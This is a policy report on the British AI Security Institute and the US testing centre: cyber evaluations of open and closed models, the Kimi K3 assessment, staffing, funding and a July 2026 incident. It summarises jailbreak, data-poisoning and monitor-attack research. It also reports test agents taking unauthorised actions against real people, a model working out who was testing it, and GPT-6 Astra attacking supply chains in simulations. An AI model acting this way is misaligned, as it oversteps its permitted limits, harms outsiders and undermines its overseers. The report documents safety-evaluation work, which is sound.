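In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to fix the problem, and then publishes. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. One difficulty is that the same trick may work on several companies' models, so telling only one company leaves the others exposed. A public tester that attacks all of their safeguards is well placed to notice this and warn each company without revealing whose model it broke first.

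The institute has found problems that affect more than one company. In October 2025, it reported with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that data poisoning, which means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves, might be easier than researchers had believed. In February 2026 it described an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and in July it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. UK AISI put all three on its public blog, where any developer can read them, including small ones with no agreement. Attackers can read them too, so the institute has to decide how much detail to include. Its private work is harder to judge because, although it has written about improving security with Anthropic and OpenAI, there is little public evidence of how often a flaw found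 in one company's model has led to a fix in another's.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. After release, the developer cannot withdraw the model or reliably monitor its use, and users can remove its safeguards. Governments therefore want to know how long open models take to match the abilities of the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is UK AISI's first public estimate of this lag.

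The institute tested two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for the earlier closed models that performed about as well. It used 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Only eight of the tasks were expert-level. It also ran the models on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with 100 million tokens per run.

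| Test | Open model | Closed model with a similar result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

UK AISI summarised this as a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro lagged by more than that on the simulated network. The low token limit on the short tasks could have been a bigger problem, since such limits can hide a lot, but each open model still matched the same closed ones when the institute repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and all 96 of its tasks.

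The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the testing. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again.

The estimate is uncertain because it rests on two models and one field. The institute also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. And while the estimate shows that GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February, it doesn't show how long open models will need to match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Defenders therefore can't count on having exactly four months, or seven.

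Any company can download an open model and test it. Getting several rivals' closed models in a form that does not refuse cyber tasks is much harder, and requires all of the developers to trust the tester. A private evaluator with the same access as a public one could also compare the models.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The next comparison was more urgent because Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The British and American bodies published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the planned release. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to the news site TechInformed.

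One of the testers' two main exercises was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it gets credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

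On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two bodies led with the finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier, which is a fair description of the race between countries. A hospital's security team might care more about the single success, because anyone would soon be able to download Kimi K3. UK AISI had recorded the same success rate for GPT-5.5 only three months earlier, though one success in ten attempts is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable.

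CAISI also combines results from many tasks into one cyber score, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If a model solves one task in eleven, its odds are 1 to 10, so a model scoring 400 points higher has even odds and solves about half of the same tasks. Most models' scores drew on several benchmarks, but the score for Moonshot's Kimi K3 came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error. The way Kimi K3 was hosted had limited which tests the two bodies could run.

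The access was also uneven because the testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American closed models, while Kimi K3's own safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This was the right comparison for measuring ability, but it probably understates how much more help a criminal could get today from Kimi K3 than from an American model with its safeguards on.

### Coordination between countries

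If every government built its own tests and made its own demands, companies would face the original problem again on a larger scale. The International Network began in November 2024 to prevent some of this. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

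The Network's third joint exercise, in 2025, was about testing agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Nine of the ten members took part. The United States did not, although the testers used CAISI's version of one of the benchmarks.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The group gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English, Telugu and Kiswahili. Some tasks asked for something harmful, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction in a file telling the agent to send private data to a stranger. On average, one model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of cases and the other in about 23 per cent, though failing to complete an innocent task could also lower a model's score.

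Two more models graded the results, and people who knew each language checked them. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The models were usually too lenient as graders. A single institute would have struggled to find this across so many languages, and it matters to any company that uses a model to grade its own safety tests. But the exact safety rates mean little, because each result came from a single run with simulated tools, and some agents seemed to realise the tools were simulated.

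The UK led the part on cybersecurity. With Australia and the EU AI Office, it ran two open models on 119 hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time to see what affected the score. The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. One model ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failures on the harder benchmark, but doubling its limit to 5 million barely improved its success rate. UK AISI later found that more tokens did help stronger models, which solved some tasks only after using 10 million or more. A token limit based on the 2025 exercise would have been out of date within about a year.

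In February 2026 the members listed eight points of agreement. They want evaluators to set a clear objective, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty, check transcripts for faults and consider different languages. These are sensible and fairly easy to agree on. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also gives five questions the members had not settled:

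- whether a test should start from a theory of how a model's ability could lead to real harm
- what to prioritise when money and staff are short
- how much to publish about dangerous abilities
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and filters, instead of the model alone

At a meeting in Seoul in July, the Network released its first best-practice guide, and three members published papers on the open questions. Canada's institute argued for sharing as much as possible while withholding dangerous data and jailbreak details. France's advised evaluators to first ask which decision a test would inform, and Singapore's discussed how to test complete systems. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents these papers as members' contributions, and they do not bind the other members.

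The guide gives detailed advice, such as adjusting prompts on one set of questions and reporting results from another, because tuning on the final questions inflates the score. But it covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a beginner, and how to interpret results. These are some of the most important parts of testing a frontier model, and would be the hardest to agree on. The Network plans to work on agents next.

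CAISI (2026) welcomed the February consensus and said it would keep advocating for US interests in the Network. This need not compromise the science, but other members may reasonably wonder whether a proposed standard is meant to improve measurement or to help American companies.

### Where a shared tester can fail

If a developer refuses to hand over an unreleased model, the comparison omits that model, which may be the one that poses the greatest risk. A tester that needs companies' goodwill also has a reason to judge them leniently. UK AISI does publish unflattering results. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But outsiders cannot see what it chose not to publish.

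Companies also have to trust the tester to treat them equally and keep their secrets. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. A developer out of favour with the president might now be more hesitant to hand over an unreleased model.

Shared tools can also spread mistakes. If a popular benchmark contains a broken task, everyone who uses it gets the same wrong answer, and their agreement looks like confirmation. UK AISI had a more serious problem in July 2026, when agents in one of its cyber tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Only the month before, it had published its engineering guide, which included advice on isolating dangerous models. By October it had changed the security of its own tests, and anyone who had copied its earlier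 methods had good reason to check their own security.

The best protection is a second tester with different tasks. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 separately and judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The gap of about six months is within the range UK AISI had found for cyber alone. This agreement is reassuring, but the two bodies are not fully independent, because CAISI has adopted some of UK AISI's sandboxing tools.

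## The people the tests require, and how they are recruited and kept

A second tester can catch the first one's mistakes only if it has its own specialists. In the summer of 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI and renamed CAISSI that autumn, had about 30 staff, and the British institute (UK AISI) had roughly three times as many or more. Both have to recruit from a fairly small group of people whom developers also want and can usually pay more.

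### What each person does

The American centre has six teams. NIST describes their work on the centre's careers page:

| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Frontier Assessment | Tests the general abilities of American and foreign models, builds software for large and fast evaluations, briefs officials |
| Cyber | Tests how well models find flaws in software and turn them into attacks |
| Chem/Bio | Tests chemical and biological abilities, including the prediction and design of molecules |
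| Agent Security | Attacks AI agents to find out how outsiders could hijack them, and writes guidance on securing them |
| Applied Systems | Studies models in real use, and checks whether tests measure what they should |
| Partnerships | Manages agreements with developers and universities, and works on guidelines and voluntary standards |

Everyone else's results depend on the machine-learning engineers, who connect a model to its tools, run it through the tasks and find out why runs fail. In the 2024 test of o1, this work included helping the model recover from its formatting errors.

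Cyber specialists design the simulated networks and judge what a model's success in one would mean for real networks. Biologists and chemists do the same for laboratory work. A model's plan for growing a virus can read well and still fail at a step that only someone with laboratory experience would notice. These specialists also know which findings are too dangerous to publish.

Statisticians decide how many tasks and attempts a test needs, and whether a difference between two models' scores is more than chance. The American centre has no separate team for this, though Applied Systems covers part of it by checking whether benchmarks are statistically sound. UK AISI has written its own statistical tools, including a method for checking how reliably a model grades other models' answers.

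Security engineers have to stop the model under test from harming the outside world and protect unreleased models from attackers. Testers hold the passwords and keys to these models, so a hostile state may find it easier to attack the tester than the developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examined this risk with the help of 39 experts. The research found no common system for granting or revoking testers' access, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Google supported the research and has its own interest in how much access outsiders get, but its competitors would presumably want this gap closed too. None of the six team descriptions on the American centre's careers page mentions securing its own test systems, though NIST may do that work for it.

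Some tests, such as those involving chemical weapons, also need people with government clearance to see classified information. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave CNN the example of testing whether models know classified information and might leak it. But a cleared tester may be unable to tell the developer exactly what was wrong with an answer.

### Thirty people and a busy month

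The published staff numbers are rough, but they suggest that UK AISI is at least three times the size of its American counterpart. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from August 2026, Gold put the American centre at roughly 30 people and UK AISI at three times that. A month earlier, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had said "more than three times". On an archived copy of its homepage, UK AISI claims over 100 technical staff, which would be more than three times the American total even without policy and administrative staff. Its organisation page, however, still gave a 2024 figure of "over 30 technical staff" next to posts from December 2025.

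NIST does not list team sizes on the careers page. If the 30 people are divided evenly, each team has five. Partnerships does not test models, and Applied Systems mostly studies how people use them. That leaves perhaps 20 people working on testing, and some of those will be managers.

Five developers have agreements with the centre. Suppose three of them plan to launch models in the same month and give access at the same time. The table shows how many days of staff time a five-person cyber team could spend on each model.

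| Length of access | One model | Three models at once |
|---|---|---|
| One working week | 25 days | about 8 days |
| Three working weeks | 75 days | 25 days |

In those eight days the team would have to adapt its scaffold, run the tasks, check the records for faults and cheating, and write up the results. UK AISI once spent two weeks on elicitation alone for a single model. Crowded months do happen, as in April 2026, when UK AISI tested both Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were getting days with a new model instead of the weeks they once had. Often they also share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, a problem that more staff would not help much.

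The calculation slightly understates what a small team can do, because software can run most of a test overnight and the team can reuse good tests on many models. Building systems for quick evaluations is part of Frontier Assessment's job. But people still have to read the records and judge strange results, and the same staff also assess foreign models, write guidance and brief officials.

There is some evidence that the difference in size affects results. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. Staffing is only one possible reason. UK AISI also has several times the money, and CAISI may have found problems that neither it nor the companies made public.

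### What leaves with a person

UK AISI keeps many of its test tasks private, so outsiders cannot learn them from its papers. The people who wrote the tasks know which ones are easier than they look, which have broken before, and what the team tried before settling on the current set-up. In November 2024, UK AISI said that its sets of tests had taken "thousands of hours" to build. Even 3,000 hours would be nearly two years' work for one person.

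Experienced testers also make it easier to compare a new model with older ones. A score of 70 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what last year's models scored on the same tasks, with the same tools and number of attempts. A newcomer can rerun those models until developers withdraw them, but after that has only the old records. Good records, such as Inspect's logs, can preserve much of this knowledge, but they do not usually explain why the testers thought a result was suspicious.

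Trust is harder to write down because it depends on experience with a particular person. A developer's safety team that has sent three unreleased models to the same tester knows whether that person keeps secrets and whether their warnings justify delaying a launch. If the tester leaves, the company's agreement with the government remains in force, but the replacement has to earn the team's trust again. The replacement may also need a security clearance. UK AISI tells applicants that the highest level of British vetting usually requires at least ten years of recent residence in the country, and the middle levels at least two. Many jobs there need neither, but a Canadian cyber expert who moved to London to join the institute might have to wait a decade to work on its most secret material.

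There are no public figures for how many testers leave either body each year, or how long it takes to replace one. The best evidence on timing is the British institute's early growth. UK AISI reported in May 2024 that its parent department had employed one AI researcher in June 2023 and that the institute now had over 30. Building a team the size of the whole American centre therefore took about eleven months, with strong support from the prime minister's office and no threat of closure. Replacing one person should be quicker, unless nobody else understood a set of tests that person worked on.

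Most evidence of turnover at the American centre comes from the press. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, mentions departures without giving a number. Transformer listed the centre's best-known scientist, Paul Christiano, as its head of AI safety in July, but CNN in August called him "previously" its senior technical adviser. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the government planned to move three senior officials there. Three people would be a tenth of a staff of 30. They would still work for the government but would probably have less time for testing.

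UK AISI's leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont was its director in December 2025. By the following November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) had signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer since 2024, became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). UK AISI kept publishing tests throughout, so a change of director need not stop the work if the technical teams stay, though outsiders can't tell how many of their members have changed.

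### Pay and hiring rules

Developers can outbid governments for most of these people. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) cites Lynne Parker, who worked on AI policy in the first Trump administration and complained that much higher wages drew experts away to private laboratories. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology advertised a research scientist job at UK AISI for £85,000 a year, plus a pension contribution of £24,624. The contribution adds 29 per cent to the salary and is better than many companies offer, but a researcher in their twenties may value it less than shares in Anthropic.

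The British government has made some pay exceptions to attract specialists. In early 2025, the AI Security Institute advertised one role outside the usual pay framework for digital jobs because the role needed deep technical expertise. Salaries for technical staff include a "technical talent allowance" on top of base pay, presumably to let the government pay more for scarce skills without raising pay across a whole grade.

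The institute's hiring rules were also a problem. British civil servants are normally hired through fair and open competition, which takes time, and a good candidate may accept a company's offer before the government has finished its interviews. In 2024 the institute took this problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. According to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the candidates were among the most heavily recruited people in their fields. The two bodies designed a process that let the institute compete for them successfully, according to Leung. The commission says it did not lower its standards, and it has since used the approach with other organisations. It is not a neutral judge of its own pilot, but extending the approach suggests that it thought the pilot had worked.

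Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praise UK AISI for bringing top technical talent into government despite salaries lower than industry's. The job has attractions that a company cannot easily match. Testers may see the next models from several companies, not just one, and then brief ministers on them. Some people will also accept less money to work on public safety.

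These attractions depend on the body having access and influence. Testers get little in return for giving up a higher salary if nobody reads their findings. One policy expert told CNN that "you have to be a missionary" to do the job at the American centre, which needed a leader well known enough to attract technical experts.

The American centre also has fewer candidates to choose from, because its employees must be US citizens and work in person. The citizenship rule excludes many of the foreign researchers who work at American AI companies, though it makes sense for people who may handle national security information. UK AISI, by contrast, announced an office in San Francisco in 2024, partly to hire there.

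Borrowing experts can partly solve the staffing problem. The agreement that the two bodies signed in April 2024 allowed for experts to move between them, and the American centre's Applied Systems team takes part in a research associateship programme run by the National Academies. A secondment can bring in a rare skill quickly, but it is temporary, so the body needs permanent staff who can learn from the visitor and take over the work.

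### Job security

New federal employees in the United States usually serve a probationary period, often of a year or two, during which they have fewer rights to appeal against dismissal. The US AI Safety Institute had opened so recently that most of its staff were still on probation in early 2025. The 497 dismissals planned at NIST that February targeted probationary employees, so the institute was unusually exposed, regardless of how its work was judged.

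Frazier treats the 497 as a loss of about 500 AI experts, which is much too high, since NIST works on everything from chips to measurement standards and the institute was a tiny part of it. Frazier is more convincing in worrying that experts considering a government job might now hesitate because it looked insecure. In March 2025, Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* reported that the institute had escaped the cuts so far, and gave some of the credit to its staff's technical expertise. But a threat of cuts can put off recruits even if the government never carries it out. Someone leaving a well-paid job wants to know that the new one will exist in a year, and the announcement had given candidates a reason to doubt it.

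On 30 September 2026, the American centre's careers page listed six teams, all marked as not hiring. It gave no reason, which could have been a lack of money, a hiring freeze, or full teams. A small body can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. If, for example, a fifth of the centre's 30 staff left each year and nobody was replaced, it would have 24 people after one year and about 19 after two. The one-fifth rate is an assumption.

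The AI Security Institute's careers page showed no open technical roles in March but listed eight openings in October 2026, although at least four of these were general invitations to express interest. A single notice of no technical openings is therefore weak evidence of decline. A freeze across all six American teams would matter much more if it lasted.

### Staff who come from developers

Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned by building one. UK AISI advertises its senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Christiano came to the American centre after working at OpenAI. Such recruits know where a model's weaknesses tend to be and which of a company's reassurances to question, but they also have a conflict of interest. A former employee may still own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to go back, and any of these could make a tester too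 lenient. A competitor might also worry that someone who used to work for its rival will learn too much about its unreleased model.

Staff who leave to work for a developer create similar problems. The new employer gains someone who knows the government's private tests and may have seen its competitors' models. Confidentiality rules can stop that person from handing over documents, but they will probably still remember how the tests work.

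Both governments have general rules against conflicts of interest. US law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, and British civil servants may need permission, sometimes with a waiting period, before they take a related job outside government. A body can also keep a tester away from a former employer's model. This is easy with 100 technical staff, but in a team of five, excluding one person removes a fifth of the staff and perhaps the only one who knows how that company's models behave. Publishing methods and having a second body repeat the test are better safeguards, because they do not depend on anyone being honest about their motives.

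People with power over an evaluation body's staffing can also have conflicts of interest. In early 2025 Elon Musk was leading the effort to cut federal staff while his AI company, xAI, had an unannounced agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. Musk could therefore influence the future of a body that might test both xAI's models and its competitors'. Some industry observers told Axios that the agreement was a good sign for the institute's survival. They may be right, but a tester should not have to depend on the goodwill of someone whose products it tests.

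Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would be a poor solution. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the American centre's director after four days, and Transformer reported that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. A rule about shares or former employers would at least treat people from every company equally. When a government removes someone because of a quarrel with one developer, other candidates learn that their careers may depend on politics.

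### The British institute's incident in July 2026

The best public evidence of how much skill and care this work needs comes from a failure at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations, and the institute took up to three days to notice. AISI's recruitment adverts, such as *Misuse Red Team*, describe it as the largest and best-funded team in the world working on the risks of advanced AI.

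The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine cyber evaluation that compared an existing simulated network with a new one. Researchers tested seven models over 122 runs. In 10 runs (about 8 per cent), agents went beyond the test and took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, which was common practice among evaluators. The agents had not broken out of the isolated test environment.

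UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but its staff deserve only part of the credit. In the most serious case, someone outside the institute recognised the danger and refused to go along. The institute admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes. In some runs, the testers had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed there was no permitted way to solve it. Setup errors cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the right instructions. The testers had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

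A more worrying cause was that the institute had not revisited an old decision soon enough. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, but by July they were much stronger and the same access was far more dangerous. Everyone involved could have followed the usual procedure correctly and still run an unsafe test. A testing body therefore needs staff who understand what the newest models can do and have the authority to stop a colleague's experiment, even one that has run safely many times before.

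The institute's security team found the problem on 28 July through general network monitoring, because nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran. Researchers began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had ended the runs and isolated the machines. They then searched all the runs with software and by hand.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and by 1 October, about nine weeks later, it was ready to resume most of its testing. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that several of its teams worked on the repairs, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. They made three changes:

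- tighter controls on internet access, which testers must now justify each time
- monitoring that watches a test while it runs and can flag or block forbidden actions
- a review of how they design tests, with extra checks that a model can solve each task in the intended way

The institute also said it would check its past tests for similar behaviour and ask METR to review the incident. METR is a sensible choice but not a complete outsider, since it built its testing platform on the institute's software.

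Later advice also warns against trusting the model. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) said that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. In November, the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warned testers not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, and it tells organisations to practise shutting down a test in an emergency.

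Someone who doubts the value of a bigger staff could fairly reply that all those people did not prevent this. The AI Security Institute also had expertise in the subject. In March it published a benchmark for measuring whether agents can escape from isolation, and in April it described how an agent inside one of its own test environments had worked out which organisation was running it. In early July its engineers published an account of searching their research platform for faults. The institute was also still recruiting, and its advert for a security engineering role closed on 19 July, nine days before the alert.

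So more staff do not guarantee safe tests, and a body that runs more tests has more chances for one to go wrong. But moving the work elsewhere would not remove the problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported incidents of their own that summer, though they have far more money to spend on security. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 involving agents in tests by Trajectory Labs, a private company.

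The incident is a better reason to add security engineers and live monitoring than to expand the staff in general, but it is a poor reason to cut staff. UK AISI could put several teams on repairs and still publish an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra in September. If the American centre had needed the same nine weeks of work, it would probably have had to move people off testing new models or keep testing with the old security.

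## Legal basis, funding and place in government

Ministers and legislators decide the size of the US centre (CAISI until autumn 2026, now CAISSI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and they can also rename, move or stop funding either body. Four things make such changes slower or less likely: a law that requires the work, funding promised for several years, a parent department that wants the work done, and agreements with developers that stay in force after a change of leader. The two bodies and the EU AI Office have different combinations of these protections.

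| | US centre | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive decision | Government decision | Commission decision, with powers set out in the AI Act |
| Money | About $15 million a year, a third of it from a temporary loan | Roughly £60–67 million a year, with £120 million more announced | Yearly EU budgets within a seven-year plan |
| Parent | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | European Commission |
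| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to evaluate |

### Laws and executive decisions

The Biden administration created the US centre by announcement, and Howard Lutnick changed its name and purpose the same way in 2025. Neither needed a vote in Congress. NIST itself is established in law and has some statutory duties on AI, so a commerce secretary who closed the centre would not end all of the government's AI work. But no statute requires NIST to employ people who test frontier models.

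The UK institute is no better protected in law. Ministers founded it, renamed it and moved it out of the science department without an act of Parliament. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, said in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act, which became law later that year, gives the enforcement powers to the Commission and treats any mention of the office as a mention of the Commission. A future Commission could therefore rename the office or split it up, but it would still have to enforce the rules until European legislators changed the Act.

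The Commission can first demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model for the evaluation, including source code. It can then tell the developer to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers that refuse risk a fine.

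The EU AI Act covers American and Chinese companies if they put a model on the European market. This makes it much stronger than a voluntary agreement, though it is less clear how far the Commission could go in requiring tests before a model goes on sale. The power to evaluate is also not much use without staff who can run the evaluations and understand the results.

### Yearly money and a temporary loan

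Reports of the US centre's budget differ because some include a loan. ABC News gave the budget as $10 million a year, which is what Congress provides. Transformer put it at about $15 million, which adds $5 million a year from a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects.

The center's funding is not very secure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the appropriation for the 2026 fiscal year as "up to $10 million", which sets a maximum but no minimum. Congress has to approve the money again each year. When it misses the deadline, as it often does, agencies usually continue at the previous year's level and can start little new work. This is a problem for the center because its tests get more expensive every year.

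The loan will also run out. If Congress still votes $10 million a year then, the centre will lose a third of its budget without anyone having decided to cut it. Agencies often have to repay at least part of such loans. If the centre had to repay the full loan over five years, it would have only $8 million a year to spend.

Computing alone could use up more than a quarter of what Congress provides. A full cyber evaluation at UK AISI's higher limits can take up to 26.75 billion tokens. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, that is about $134,000 for one model in one field. Testing 20 models a year would cost about $2.7 million, unless the developers supplied the computing free.

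### The British budget

Press comparisons with its American counterpart are the best guide to the UK institute's annual budget, and two of them give similar estimates. ABC News put the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British figure, which implies around $80 million. Transformer put British funding at almost six times the American total, which implies a little under $90 million if that total is $15 million.

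On 24 October 2026 the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and work on technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives this as $161 million. At that exchange rate, the institute's existing budget would be about £60 million to £67 million a year.

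The Treasury listed the £120 million as a single total, so its effect on the institute's annual budget depends on how many years it has to cover. Spread over two years, it would nearly double that budget, and over four it would add a little under half. Even over four years, the increase would be about $40 million a year, well over twice the American centre's whole budget.

British governments usually set departments' budgets for several years at a time in a spending review, which helps a testing body offer three-year jobs or commit to large purchases of computing. These budgets are not guaranteed, since a new government can hold a new review. The EU's seven-year budget plan is harder to reopen, but the current one ends in 2027, so the AI Office's funding from 2028 depends on the next negotiation.

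### The parent department

The Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth. Transformer points out that this could put it at odds with a centre meant to look for dangers in American products. Placing the centre in NIST partly addresses this problem, because NIST is a measurement agency with few rules to enforce, and companies are used to working with it.

Commerce also controls exports, a power most departments lack, and used it in 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre seems to have tested the model involved only days earlier, but Transformer reported that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. A testing body gains little from belonging to a powerful department if the people making the decision can leave it out.

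Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while War knows more about military use and State about diplomacy. Each would have its own conflict of interest. The Department of War, for example, might see a model's hacking ability as useful to the military and give less weight to its risks.

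The European Commission has mixed aims too, because it promotes European AI as well as policing it.

UK AISI has moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the US centre now reports informally to the White House. Both changes brought testers closer to the head of government, but the American one caused much more alarm. Critics told ABC News that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others thought the change might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

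They could both be right. The American arrangement is worrying because the centre had already stopped publishing its research, so outsiders have little chance of noticing if politics changes a result. An informal arrangement also leaves it unclear who may give the testers orders. UK AISI still publishes, which gives it some protection, but its closeness to the prime minister could become a weakness if the next one has no interest in AI.

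### Agreements with developers

A voluntary agreement outlasts a change of leader only if both sides still want it. The American centre has done fairly well at keeping its agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated their Biden-era agreements under President Trump instead of ending them, and the centre's partnership with UK AISI also continued.

However, a developer can stop providing access while an agreement remains in force. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked leading developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17 days. The Cabinet Office then announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was testing the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

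Seventeen days matters a lot when testers sometimes get a new model only days before release. The institute lost its early access even though nobody in Britain had cut its budget or changed its duties. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give developers a reason to refuse such a request from the US government. The law might also force developers to choose between the two governments, and the American one has far more power over them.

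### The bills to put the US centre into law

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would write the centre's existence and duties into statute and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The administration made its own name change in the autumn, which superseded the one in the bill.

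The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. That is double the 2026 appropriation, but only a third more than the centre has once its loan is included. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could then do much the same as now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Obernolte called the amount in the bill "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House procedural rule prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. The Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure and promised to keep working on it. Obernolte also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He acknowledged that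 nobody yet knew the right number of experts or amount of money. However, a cap written into law would be hard to lift quickly if testing suddenly needed more people.

The bill's only provision on the centre's location is a study of whether to move it out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to its own agency within the department. The study would also consider whether the centre needs more powers and money.

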